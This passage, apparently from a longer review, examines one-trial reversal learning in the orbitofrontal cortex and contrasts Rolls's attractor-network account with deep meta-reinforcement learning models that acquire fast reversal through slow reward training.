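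The 96% figure comes from practised and selected people, however. The researchers excluded three other volunteers who did not reverse reliably in one trial or did not win enough points. They also did not fit reinforcement learning models to the scanner data, partly because the volunteers had already learned the task and there was "in a sense no learning to be analyzed". The scans therefore cannot show how people acquire the skill.

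The researchers compared brain activity at the surprising loss with activity at an ordinary win. The right lateral OFC (the outer part of the region) and the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus were more active at the loss, as were parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the parietal cortex. The volunteers had pressed the button in both cases, so the press does not explain the difference.

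The size of the outcome might explain it, because a loss of 25 points is 50 points worse than a win of 25. To rule this out, the researchers also compared reversals with control trials where pressing the button earned nothing. They found the same regions, but the outcomes still differed by 25 points. They also looked at how the lateral OFC responded to a loss without a reversal, using the 5 points that volunteers lost whenever they correctly held back. The response was weaker and not significant after correction for testing the whole brain. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since a loss that is five times smaller and fully expected should produce a weaker response even in a region that signals only loss or surprise. A better control would be an equally large, equally unexpected loss that the volunteers knew had nothing to do with a reversal.

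*Learning to Change* (Kringelbach, 2004) describes two earlier experiments that differ on whether the lateral OFC signals loss or a need to change behaviour. In one, volunteers played a reversal game for money, and activity in the lateral OFC rose with the amount they lost, as it would if the region signalled loss. In the other, volunteers tried to keep choosing the happier of two people, and had to switch when that person stopped smiling. The person's expression turned angry in one version and neutral in another, and the lateral OFC was active at reversals in both. A neutral face is not much of a punishment, so this result favours a signal to change behaviour, although a volunteer who expected a smile could still find its absence disappointing.

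Rolls also relies on patients because scans cannot show that a brain region is needed for reversal. In the tests he reviewed in 1999, patients won points by touching one shape on a screen and lost a point if they touched the other, until the shapes' roles swapped without warning. Of the nine patients with reversal scores and damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes, which includes the OFC, six did not complete a reversal in 30 trials. All seven comparison patients, whose damage lay elsewhere, completed at least one. Patients who did worse at reversal also tended to behave less appropriately in company (a rank correlation of 0.76) and to report bigger changes in their emotions since the injury (0.66).

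These correlations are strong, but a larger injury could cause all three problems without one causing another. The injuries in the early studies were also poorly localized. Kringelbach reports that later tests on patients with surgical damage found a clear impairment only when the lateral OFC was damaged on both sides, which is better evidence about which area is responsible. Researchers still dispute how much of the similar impairment in macaques comes from losing OFC cells.

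A rule is harder to infer from the patients' behavior. Their main error was to keep touching the shape that used to win. A model-free learner with a moderate learning rate would stop doing that after a few losses, so these patients had lost something more basic than the ability to switch after a single loss. Many could also say what the right response was while making the wrong one. They evidently still knew the rule, at least in words, but that knowledge no longer controlled what they did.

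### The Deco and Rolls model

Deco and Rolls (2005), in *Synaptic and spiking dynamics underlying reward reversal in the orbitofrontal cortex*, modelled how a network of cells could reverse in one trial. The centre of the model is an attractor network, a recurrent network in which a group of cells excite one another strongly enough to keep firing after their input has gone. The toy unit described earlier is a version of this with one cell. In the model, the network stores which rule currently applies. With the monkeys' green and blue stimuli, the process goes like this:

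1. While green is good, the cells for the rule "green pays" keep one another firing between trials.
2. When green appears, input from these rule cells biases the network so that green activates the cells for reward, and the animal licks. When blue appears, the same rule cells lead it to be treated as bad, and the animal holds back.
3. Green turns bad. The animal licks for it and gets saline, and non-reward cells fire and shut down the active rule cells.
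4. The cells for the rule "blue pays" become active and keep one another firing.
5. When blue next appears, the new rule connects it to the cells for reward. The animal licks, although its last lick for blue brought saline.

The memory of which stimulus is good is held entirely in neural activity, and no connection changes strength. One rule sets the value of both stimuli, so a single event changes both values at once.

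Step 4 needs an extra mechanism, because the old rule cells could start firing again after the shutdown. One standard solution in attractor networks is fatigue, in which recently active cells or connections become less effective for a while. The previously inactive group then has the advantage when activity returns.

Step 2 also needs an intermediate layer of cells, because a reward cell can't detect a match just by adding its inputs. Suppose green scores 1 and blue scores −1, and the rule "green is rewarded" scores 1 and "blue is rewarded" scores −1. A stimulus is good when its score matches the rule's. A single reward cell that adds the two scores with weights a and b receives a + b when green appears and is rewarded, and −a − b when blue appears and is rewarded. These two totals average zero. The two mismatches give a − b and b − a, which also average zero, so no choice of weights can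 make both matches come out higher than both mismatches. Each cell in the intermediate layer must therefore respond to one combination, such as "green, while green is rewarded", as the six conditional cells in the 1983 recordings did. Rolls and Grabenhorst (2008) include conditional reward cells in their account of reversal for this sort of purpose.

The standard account also includes cells that signal negative reward prediction errors, which is another name for the non-reward cells. In its update rule, such an error lowers one value slightly, but in the Deco and Rolls model it discards the current rule. The two accounts therefore differ in what the error does, and finding error signals in the OFC does not by itself support either.

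Rolls considers the model more realistic than abstract ones in which a learning algorithm switches between states, because its cells add up inputs and fire much as real ones do. But the modellers build in most of what makes it reverse. They supply two exactly opposite rules, decide which stimulus is good under each, and wire the non-reward signal to reset the rule network. The model shows that cells could carry out one-trial reversal, but it does not explain how an animal that starts without these features acquires them over a series of reversals. Rolls and Deco wrote in *Non-reward neural mechanisms in the orbitofrontal cortex* that little was known about how neurons compute the non-reward signal, and they proposed a mechanism.

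Resetting the rule after one missing reward also suits only tasks where rewards are reliable. If two options are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time, a subject that switches after every loss will choose the better option on only 80% of trials and win 68% of the time, even if the options never reverse. A subject that stayed with the better option would win 80% of the time. For a probabilistic task, the model would need to add up evidence over several losses before it gave up a rule.

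### Stimuli or actions

Rolls insists that this kind of reversal concerns the value of stimuli, not of actions. That places it in the first of his two stages of emotional learning, and much of his theory therefore depends on the claim.

The Go-NoGo task is not well suited to testing the claim, because the monkey should always respond to the good stimulus and never to the bad one. A cell that switches from green to blue could therefore be signalling either that blue is valuable or that the monkey is about to lick. The timing fits both explanations, since the reversing cells began to respond differently to the two stimuli after about 250 milliseconds, and the monkeys usually licked between 350 and 450 milliseconds after the shutter opened. The conditional cells are much better evidence. A cell that fires for green when green is good, but does not fire for blue when blue is good, cannot be signalling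 a lick, because the monkey licks in both cases.

Another cell fired at the sight of a particular syringe if the monkey had last tasted saline from it, but not if the syringe had last given glucose. The monkey did not have to choose between licking and holding back. Together, these cells are fair evidence that some OFC cells follow the value of stimuli. Showing that actions play no part in the reversal itself would require a task where each stimulus calls for a different movement, so that value could reverse while the movements stayed the same.

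### The dispute over rodents

Rolls also claims, with varying confidence, that rodents cannot do one-trial reversal. The introduction to the 2020 imaging paper calls it a primate specialisation that rodents cannot perform, but the discussion says only that rodents "are not known to be able" to do it. *The orbitofrontal cortex* (Rolls, Cheng and Feng, 2020), a review published a day before the imaging paper, says that this ability "may not occur in rodents".

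Part of Rolls's evidence is anatomical. The primate OFC is more developed than the rodent OFC and receives information about objects from advanced visual areas. This makes a difference between the species plausible, but it does not show how fast a rat can reverse. The behavioural evidence he cites includes a study of how frontal damage affects rats' ability to reverse repeatedly between two places. The designers of such a study had no particular reason to find out how fast a healthy rat could become. Damage to the rat OFC also slows reversal, so the region helps rodents to reverse, whatever the mechanism.

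The biggest difficulty for the claim is the difference in training. Rodents often get only one reversal, and an inexperienced monkey would also reverse slowly the first time.

The choice of stimulus also matters. Researchers often train rodents with odours, and Rolls's macaques took 20 to 80 trials to reverse an odour discrimination. If monkeys had been tested only with odours and rats only with places, the monkeys might have looked slower. A fair comparison would give each species many reversals between one pair of stimuli, in a sense it uses well, with completely reliable rewards. It would measure what the animal does the first time it meets the other stimulus after a loss. Rolls's evidence does not include such a comparison, so it supports only the weaker claim that one-trial reversal may not occur in rodents.

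## How slow training can produce a fast learner

Deco and Rolls built the ability to reverse into their network, whereas monkeys and people acquire it with practice. In 2016, two groups showed how a network could acquire a similar ability through slow training by reward on thousands of related tasks. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues called the effect deep meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Duan, Schulman and colleagues described it in *RL²* as fast reinforcement learning by way of slow reinforcement learning. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick proposed that the brain does something similar.

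### The three ingredients

Meta-RL needs a recurrent network, a family of related tasks, and inputs that include the network's last action and the reward that followed it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights.

The tasks must differ from one another. If the left option were always better, training could just store "choose left" in the weights. When the better option changes from task to task, the network has to learn how to find it. The tasks must also share some structure, or practice on one would not help with the next.

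The reward input is just as important. When Wang and colleagues removed it in 2016 and left everything else in place, the networks performed at chance, because none of their remaining inputs depended on which option was being rewarded.

Earlier work had used the same method without reward. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and others trained recurrent networks on a series of related problems, giving them at each step the correct answer to the previous one. Those networks also kept improving on new problems after training had stopped. In the reinforcement learning version, the network is given only its own action and the resulting reward, not the correct answer.

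Wang and colleagues used a type of recurrent network called long short-term memory (LSTM). A plain recurrent unit has to learn very precise weights just to copy its own activity from one step to the next, but an LSTM unit keeps its contents unless something changes them:

c_t = m_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here c_t is what the unit holds at step t, and g_t is new information computed from the inputs and the activity of the other units. The gates m_t and i_t range from 0 to 1 and also depend on the current inputs and activity. The unit keeps its old contents when m_t is 1 and i_t is 0, and replaces them when m_t is 0 and i_t is 1. A third gate controls how much of its contents the unit passes on. A trained network can therefore hold a fact for many trials and discard it in one. Duan and colleagues used a related type of gated unit and a different training algorithm, so the effect does not depend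 on one design.

### One training episode

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The player repeatedly chooses between two arms, and each pays out with its own probability. In the 2016 experiments, one episode went as follows:

1. A program picks new payoff probabilities, say 0.3 for the left arm and 0.8 for the right. It resets the network's activity but leaves the weights as they were after the last episode.
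2. The network receives its inputs, which are its last action, the reward for it and the number of the trial. On the first trial there is no last action or reward to report.
3. The units combine these inputs with their own activity from the previous step to produce new activity.
4. Two outputs read this activity. The policy output gives a probability for each arm, and the program draws the network's choice from those probabilities. The value output is a single number that estimates the reward still to come.
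5. The chosen arm pays or does not pay, and the choice and the reward become inputs for the next trial. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for 100 trials.
6. The training algorithm goes back over the episode and changes the weights slightly. A new episode then starts with new probabilities.

The slow process in step 6 is the outer loop, and the fast adaptation in steps 2 to 5 is the inner loop. According to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single recurrent network contains both loops, so they are not separate modules.

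The reset in step 1 erases whatever the network's activity held about the old probabilities, so only the weights carry information from one bandit to the next. Duan and colleagues also trained networks on tasks that allow several attempts, such as a maze that the network can run through more than once. They kept the activity from one attempt to the next and reset it only when the maze changed. They trained these networks to maximise the total reward over all the attempts at a task, so a network does well if it explores early and uses what it finds later.

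### The training update

Wang and colleagues trained their networks with an actor-critic algorithm, in which the policy output is the actor and the value output is the critic. For each step t of an episode, the algorithm moves the weights in this direction:

δ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t; θ) + β_v δ_t ∇V(s_t; θ) + β_e ∇H(π(· | s_t; θ))

where

δ_t = R_t − V(s_t; θ)

R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1}r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}; θ)

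The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the set of all the network's weights, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to them would most increase the quantity that follows.
- s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the network took, and π(a_t | s_t; θ) is the probability that the policy output gave to that action.
- V(s_t; θ) is the value output.
- r_t is the reward for the action at step t, and R_t is the total of that reward and later ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
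- k is the number of steps until the episode ends, up to a set limit. The last term of R_t stands in for rewards beyond that limit and drops out if the episode has ended.
- δ_t is the reward prediction error.
- H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when the network is equally likely to choose any option.
- β_v and β_e set how much the second and third terms count.

Suppose three trials remain, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. Then R_t is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the value output was 1.5, δ_t is 0.31. Because δ_t is positive, the first term makes the network more likely to repeat that choice in that situation, and the second raises the value output towards 1.81. If the value output had been 2.2, δ_t would have been −0.39, and both changes would have been in the opposite direction. The entropy term keeps the network from settling on one option too early in training. In the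 2016 bandit experiments, its weight β_e started at 1 and fell to 0.

This prediction error includes rewards from later trials, unlike the r − Q of the simple update rule. An early choice that goes unrewarded can still have a high R_t if it helps the network find the better arm and win on later trials, so training can reward exploration.

The algorithm also has to train the network to retain information across trials. It uses a method called backpropagation through time, which traces the effects of activity on early trials on later choices backwards through the recurrent connections. If information about what happened on trial 3 would have improved the choice on trial 40, the weights change to preserve that kind of information.

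### What the frozen weights show

After training, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate of the outer loop to zero and tested the networks on new bandits. Each network started every test episode with the same weights and the same reset activity, but by the end it was mostly choosing left on some bandits and right on others. Because its weights were fixed, only changes in its activity could have produced this difference.

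The weights still determine how activity responds to each outcome. Duan and colleagues describe the weights as holding the fast learning algorithm and the activity as holding that algorithm's current state.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows this division clearly. Their network played a bandit with eleven arms for only five trials per episode. One of the first ten arms paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but its payout revealed which arm paid 5. For example, a payout of 0.2 meant that the second arm paid 5. The good arm changed in every episode, but the eleventh arm was always the informative one.

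The trained network chose the eleventh arm first, then the good arm on all four remaining trials. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with about 11 for trying the other arms one at a time until finding the good one. The network's weights stored the fact that the eleventh arm is always worth checking, while its activity stored the fact that the second arm is good this time.

With its weights frozen, the network could be using its activity either to update a value for each arm or, as Bayesian interpretations propose, to infer which of several familiar situations it is in.

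### How well the networks learn

Wang and colleagues measured performance by regret, which is the expected reward a player loses by choosing the worse arm. If the arms pay with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. A player who chooses at random for 100 trials has an expected regret of 25, and one who knows the better arm from the start has a regret of zero.

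They trained the networks for 20,000 episodes on bandits whose two probabilities were independent of each other and could fall anywhere from 0 to 1. They then compared the networks with three standard methods:

- **Gittins indices** score each arm by its likely payoff and by how much a player could gain from learning more about it.
- **UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, and the bonus shrinks as the player tries that arm more often.
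- **Thompson sampling** draws a plausible payoff for each arm, given the results so far, and picks the arm with the highest draw.

The networks had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but higher regret than Gittins indices. Wang and colleagues tried 100 combinations of training settings and reported the average of the top five networks, but they chose those five on one half of the test episodes and measured them on the other half.

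Duan and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with more arms and varied game lengths. They tuned the standard methods for each game and gave the Bayesian ones the true distribution of payoff probabilities, so the network was tested against strong baselines. The table shows the average total reward for some of these games.

| Trials | Arms | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins indices | Trained network |
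|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did as well as the best methods in short games but fell behind in long ones, most clearly with 50 arms and 500 trials. It could slightly outscore Gittins indices, which are a very strong benchmark for a game of 100 trials but not an upper limit on the score. Wang and colleagues call the indices optimal for games of fixed length, but Duan and colleagues describe them more accurately as optimal for games that go on forever with discounted rewards, and had to use approximations to compute them.

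To find out why the network fell behind in the hardest game, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices given by Gittins indices. This network performed as well as the indices, so its activity could carry out a better learning algorithm than the one that training by reward had found. They saw a similar pattern in random tasks where each action also changed the network's situation. The network trained by reward beat every standard method when it had 10 attempts at a task, but not when it had 100.

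The fast learner also needs a lot of training. Wang and colleagues used 20,000 episodes containing two million choices, whereas UCB needs no training. A general method such as UCB is the better choice for someone who will face only a few bandits. The case for meta-RL is stronger when the tasks have a structure that general methods ignore.

### When one arm reveals the other

Wang and colleagues tested this with two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always summed to 1. If the left arm gives a reward 30% of the time, the right arm gives one 70% of the time, so every outcome on one arm is evidence about both.

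Suppose the left arm's probability of reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the first try on the left earns nothing. The best estimate for the left arm then falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the arms are independent, the estimate for the right arm stays at 1/2. If the probabilities sum to 1, it rises to 2/3, so the gap between the two estimates is twice as large as it is with independent arms.

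Networks trained on such linked arms found the better arm sooner than networks trained on independent arms, and did about as well as Gittins indices, which treat the arms as separate. Because the probabilities summed to 1 in every training episode, the outer loop shaped the networks' activity to exploit the link, without their being given that rule explicitly.

Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent ones, presumably because they still treated a loss on one arm as a sign that the other was more likely to give a reward. But networks trained on linked arms with probabilities of only 0.1 and 0.9, or only 0.25 and 0.75, also did well when the probabilities could take any values that summed to 1.

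A network trained on linked arms uses a loss on A as evidence about B, even though model-free reinforcement learning set its weights. Rolls's argument about one-trial reversal therefore applies to the training algorithm, whose updates were far too small to change a choice within a few trials, but not to the trained network.

The learner produced by training can also change how fast it learns. In another experiment, the payoff probabilities shifted often within some episodes and rarely within others. The networks behaved as if their learning rate was higher when the probabilities shifted often. They also had lower regret than the simple update rule with its best fixed learning rate, which was 0.5.

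### The same idea applied to the brain

In the 2018 theory, the recurrent network stands for the prefrontal cortex together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect to it. Dopamine carries the prediction error δ_t and adjusts the network's synapses. The related tasks are those an animal meets over its life.

Wang and colleagues keep the standard view that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. They propose that, over a long series of tasks, these errors mainly shape how prefrontal activity responds to outcomes, rather than revaluing options from trial to trial. That activity then lets the animal adapt to each new task. This would explain why an animal with a lot of experience of reversals switches faster than its synapses seem to change, but it doesn't predict the same speed in an animal's first reversal.

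The model is very simplified. In most of the simulations, a single network of 48 units stands for the whole prefrontal cortex, with no separate OFC. Wang and colleagues note that the brain data they consider come mostly from circuits through the upper part of the prefrontal cortex, and they leave the roles of particular regions to later work. They looked for broad resemblances between the model and animal data, without fitting the model's parameters to the data. The theory therefore gives a general account of how a brain could acquire fast learning, but it explains little about what the OFC contributes.

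### Harlow's monkeys

Researchers knew that animals could learn how to learn long before anyone trained a network to do it. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a series of problems. In each one, a monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one covering a well with food in it and the other covering an empty well. The experimenter then shuffled the objects' left and right positions, and the monkey chose again. After six trials, Harlow brought out two new objects.

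The monkey can only guess on the first trial of each problem. After that, it should keep choosing the same object if it hid food and switch to the other if it did not. According to Medin (1972), the monkeys worked through 344 problems. On the first eight, they chose correctly on the second trial only 52% of the time, about chance, and improved gradually over later trials. On the last problems, they did nearly all of their learning between the first and second trials.

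Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. The network had to turn its view to a cross in the centre, then to one of two photographs that appeared on either side. The reward was 1 for choosing the correct photograph and −1 for the wrong one. Each pair appeared for six trials in shuffled positions before a new pair replaced it. An image-processing network received the screen as an image of 84 by 84 pixels and passed its output to a recurrent network of 256 units.

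After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the networks on photographs they had never seen. The successful networks were at chance on the first trial and nearly perfect from the second, as Harlow's monkeys had been. The networks could not have stored the answers in their weights, because the photographs were new.

A network could perhaps have succeeded with a cruder method, such as remembering the wrong photograph and avoiding it. To check, Wang and colleagues trained networks on a version of the task in which the wrong photograph was new on every trial, and performance was the same.

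But only 14 of the 50 copies that Wang and colleagues trained reached the maximum score. The copies differed only by random variation in how they started. The published learning curves, which look a lot like Harlow's, average only those 14 and cover only the part of training from when a network rose above chance to when it approached the maximum. This selection guaranteed that the curves would start low and end high. It did not guarantee how their shape would change, and the sharp improvement between the first and second trials is a real similarity to the monkeys. The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce a learner like Harlow's monkeys, but not that it reliably does.

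It is unclear how many of the other 36 copies failed to learn the rule. All the networks also had to learn to process images and hold their view steady, and they spent much of their early training scoring nothing. Some may never have got past that stage. In the 2016 version of the experiment, which had ten trials per pair, 26% of copies with one recurrent layer and 43% of copies with two reached the maximum. This suggests that network design accounts for some of the failures.

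The networks also had far more practice, training on some 3.2 million problems (about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task), compared with 344 for the monkeys. The comparison is partly unfair to the networks, because the monkeys could already see, reach and recognise objects. But it is still unclear whether a process as slow as the outer loop could teach a monkey the rule in 344 problems.

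In Harlow's task, the rewarded object stays the same until a new pair arrives, so the task does not involve reversal. Win-stay/lose-shift solves it, as long as the rule applies to objects and not positions. The simulation does show that reward can teach a network that has failed once with one object to switch to another it has never chosen.

### Where the value output fits in

In the basic design, the policy and value outputs both read the same recurrent units, but the value output does not feed back into the network. It affects training through δ_t, and because the two outputs share those units, training it also shapes the activity that choices depend on. Once the weights are frozen, deleting the value output would not change the network's choices.

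The prediction errors that Wang and colleagues report from frozen networks in the basic design also had no effect on the network. Wang and colleagues calculated them to compare with recordings of dopamine cells. A value output that looks like a brain signal is therefore no evidence that value guides the network's choices. The recurrent units could still carry information about value that does guide those choices, but testing this would require changing the units' activity.

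Wang and colleagues also built a variant in which the value output does affect choice. It has two recurrent networks of 48 units each, a critic and an actor. The critic receives the reward and produces the value output. The actor makes the choices and receives the prediction error instead of the reward. The value output is part of that error, so a change in the value output can alter the actor's next choice even when all the weights are frozen. They report that this variant behaved much like the basic one on their other tasks.

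Wang and colleagues used the variant to simulate an experiment in which other researchers interfered with dopamine in rats. The rats chose between a lever that reliably gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When the researchers blocked dopamine as a reward arrived from one lever, the rats came to choose that lever less. In the simulation, the reliable option gave a reward of 1, and the risky one gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. Whenever the risky option gave its reward, the simulation subtracted 4 from the prediction error that the actor received. The network chose that option less, although its weights could not change.

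On the standard account, blocking dopamine changes the rats' synapses. The simulation shows that it could also change their choices directly, by feeding false information about the reward into prefrontal activity. In a blog post about the work, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick also argued that the frozen weights show that a dopamine-like signal carries information as well as adjusting weights. The basic design does not support that conclusion, because its network receives the reward itself as an input. Only the variant tests whether the prediction error can provide the same information. It shows that the error can, but not that dopamine does so in a brain.

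## Reversal and value signals in the trained networks

Wang and colleagues also tested their networks on tasks that other researchers had used with monkeys, rats and people, again freezing the weights before every test. One of these tasks includes the event central to Rolls's argument about one-trial reversal, in which a stimulus changes in value while the animal is looking at a different one.

### The target that did not appear

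Bromberg-Martin and colleagues published the original experiment in 2010. On each trial, a target appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the monkey had to look at it. Only one side brought juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. The experimenters recorded dopamine cells as the target appeared, when the cells' response depends on how much juice the monkey expects.

When the left target had been giving a reward and then failed to, the dopamine cells' response to the right target changed dramatically on the next trial. This happened even though the right target had given no reward the last time the monkey looked at it. If the brain kept a separate value for each target, the response should have stayed much the same.

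Suppose the left target is worth 1 and the right target 0 before the failure on the left. Just before a target appears, a learner expects the average of the two values, since either target may come. The prediction error is the value of the target that appears minus that average. The table leaves out discounting and the rewards of later trials.

| Learner, after one failure on the left | Value of left | Value of right | Error if left appears | Error if right appears |
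|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate values, α = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Separate values, α = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats the targets as linked | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Only the learner that links the two targets has a positive error when the right target appears.

In the simulated version, each trial had four steps: a central cue, a target, an action and an outcome. The good target gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0, while a wrong action gave −1. After every fifth trial, the targets' rewards had a 50% chance of swapping. Wang and colleagues trained the network for 500,000 trials, froze its weights, and calculated prediction errors from its value output around the swaps. The errors followed the same pattern as the responses of the monkeys' dopamine cells, including the change for the target that had not appeared since the swap.

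The network's activity shows how it reverses. Wang and colleagues reduced the activity of all 48 units to the two dimensions along which it varied most. At the start of a trial, before any target appeared, the activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which target was currently rewarded. When an outcome revealed that the rewarded target had changed, the activity moved to the other cluster by the start of the next trial. This resembles the activity of the one cell that Thorpe and colleagues found in the OFC that fired before the monkey could see the stimulus, and only while the monkey was treating blue as good.

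The match with dopamine is not exact. In the monkeys, the dopamine response was smaller for an inferred change than for one they had experienced directly, while the network's two responses were about the same size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that, in recordings from other monkeys, responses in the lateral habenula, a small region that can suppress dopamine cells, were much more similar in the two cases, as were the monkeys' reaction times. That makes the mismatch less serious, but the theory is about dopamine cells, and the simulation does not explain why their response to the inferred change is weaker.

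The task also did not test choice. The correct response was to look where the target indicated, whether or not that target was rewarded, so the policy output did not need information about which target was good. The network learned to track this information because training also required the value output to predict reward. The result shows that a network can learn to revalue a stimulus it has not sampled, but a task with a real choice is needed to show that it acts on the new value.

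### An inference that changes the choice

The two-step task provides such a choice. Daw and colleagues introduced it in 2011 to separate model-free from model-based learning in people, and Wang and colleagues used a version that Miller and colleagues had given to rats. Each trial starts with a choice between actions 1 and 2. Action 1 leads to state X 80% of the time and to state Y 20% of the time, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Before each trial, the states have a 2.5% chance of swapping reward probabilities, so they swap every 40 trials on average.

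Trials with an uncommon transition show whether a subject is using knowledge of how the task works. Suppose a subject takes action 1, lands in Y by chance and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits action 1 and becomes more likely to repeat it. A subject who knows how the task works infers that Y is probably the good state and that action 2 is the better way to reach it. In that case, action 2 leads to reward 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and action 1 only 26%.

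Wang and colleagues trained eight copies of the network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. With their weights frozen, the copies chose as a model-based learner would. Their choices closely resembled those of Miller's rats, which also tended to switch after a reward that followed an uncommon transition. Earlier trials also influenced the networks' choices much as they influenced the rats'.

The prediction errors supported the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that, in one of the trained copies, errors from a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors. The part of the model-free algorithm's errors that did not overlap with the model-based ones accounted for essentially none (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷).

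The network behaved in a purely model-based way, unlike the people in Daw's study, who used a mixture of strategies. Daw and colleagues had found signs of model-based prediction errors in the human ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine, and the network reproduces this, the most surprising part of their finding. Reproducing the mixture of strategies would require something the single network lacks, such as a second learner that stores values in its weights.

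The two-step task also includes an inference about an unsampled option. Because one state always gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, a single unrewarded visit to X, starting from even odds, makes it 90% likely that Y is the good state. The subject should then take action 2 next, even without having visited Y. The model-based algorithm that closely matched the network's errors makes this inference by keeping a single estimate of which state is good. A network could also make the switch without planning through the transitions, by recognising which of two familiar situations it is in and recalling the best action for that situation.

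### What this does to Rolls's argument

Rolls's basic point still holds. The first two rows of the table above show that a learner with separate values fails in the dopamine task, just as it does in the Go-NoGo task.

But in the 2020 imaging paper, Rolls and colleagues also make the stronger claim that model-free reinforcement learning "has no mechanism for learning to switch the rule" about which stimulus is currently rewarded. The simulations are good evidence against that. As with the linked bandit arms, the training was model-free and nobody specified the link between the two targets, yet the network's activity came to change as though it were following a rule about both.

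Rolls had already conceded that reinforcement learning could be applied to one-trial reversal if someone provided the algorithm with a model of it. In the simulations, slow model-free training supplied that model. So Rolls is right that the trained animal must have more than a list of separately updated values, but one-trial reversal does not show that the animal acquired the rest through anything other than model-free learning. The networks also improve on the Deco and Rolls attractor model in this respect, because its builders supplied the two opposite rules.

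However, none of the 2018 simulations used Rolls's Go-NoGo task, where the correct response to an unsampled stimulus changes from holding back to responding. The network in the dopamine task also saw about 50,000 swaps between the same two targets during training, whereas Rolls's volunteers worked out the rule in some practice trials before their scan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both this task and the two-step task alternate between two versions that might become familiar. Neither simulation shows that a network could reverse in one trial with a pair of targets it had never seen. The Harlow networks handled new pairs, but their task had no reversals.

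### Units that track choices, rewards and value

The prefrontal cortex encodes the value of options as well as a rule about which one is good. In 2016, Tsutsui and colleagues recorded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between two targets for juice. They found cells that encoded the monkey's last choice, its last reward, the current value of the targets and its upcoming choice. They concluded that the cells built up these values trial by trial from recent experience.

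In the simulated version of this task, an option becomes more likely to pay the longer the network ignores it:

p(a) = 1 − (1 − p₀(a))^(n(a) + 1)

Here p₀(a) is the option's baseline probability and n(a) is the number of trials since the last choice of that option. Suppose the two baselines are 0.4 and 0.1. A subject that keeps choosing the first option gets juice from it 40% of the time. After four trials without being chosen, the second option gives juice with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, so it becomes the slightly better choice. The best strategy is roughly to divide choices between the options in proportion to how much juice each one yields, which is what monkeys do.

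The network also learned to match its choices to the yields. Wang and colleagues trained it for about 15,000 episodes that left out certain ranges of baseline probabilities, and it still matched when tested on those ranges. Its choices depended on recent rewards and choices, whose influence varied over past trials much as it did in earlier monkey data from Lau and Glimcher.

Wang and colleagues found units in the network whose activity correlated with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value. The strongest signal was the coming action. The correlations with the last action and the last reward are unsurprising, because both were inputs to the network, and almost any network that used them would have units that correlated with them. The correlation with value is more informative, because value was not an input and the network had to compute it from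 several trials.

The comparison with the monkeys is loose, though. The published figure gives the proportion of cells that carried each variable for the monkeys, but the average strength of the correlation across units for the network. These measures can show a similar pattern even if the brain and the network don't have similar numbers of value cells. The values of the left and right options were also almost mirror images (a correlation of −0.95), so Wang and colleagues analysed only the left. A unit that seems to represent the value of the left option could equally represent a preference for left over right.

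A bigger difficulty in connecting this result to Rolls is that the simulated task did not separate the object from the action that selected it. The simulation therefore can't show whether the network learned object value or action value, a difference that Rolls's account depends on. Wang and colleagues say that they did not focus on this difference.

Botvinick and colleagues describe an earlier comparison that bears more directly on the OFC. In 2017, Song and colleagues used reward to train a recurrent network on a task in which monkeys had chosen between different amounts of two juices. In the original recordings, some OFC cells followed the value of the chosen juice, some followed the value of one particular juice, and others signalled which juice the monkey had chosen. Song and colleagues found units with closely similar patterns in their network. This suggests that reward training can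 produce OFC-like value signals, but the task did not involve reversal.

### Learning faster when the world changes faster

In 2007, Behrens and colleagues studied how people adjust their learning rate. Volunteers chose between two options whose reward probabilities held steady for a while and then changed repeatedly. They behaved as if their learning rate was higher in the volatile periods, as an ideal statistical learner's would be. Activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex followed the ideal learner's estimate of the task's volatility.

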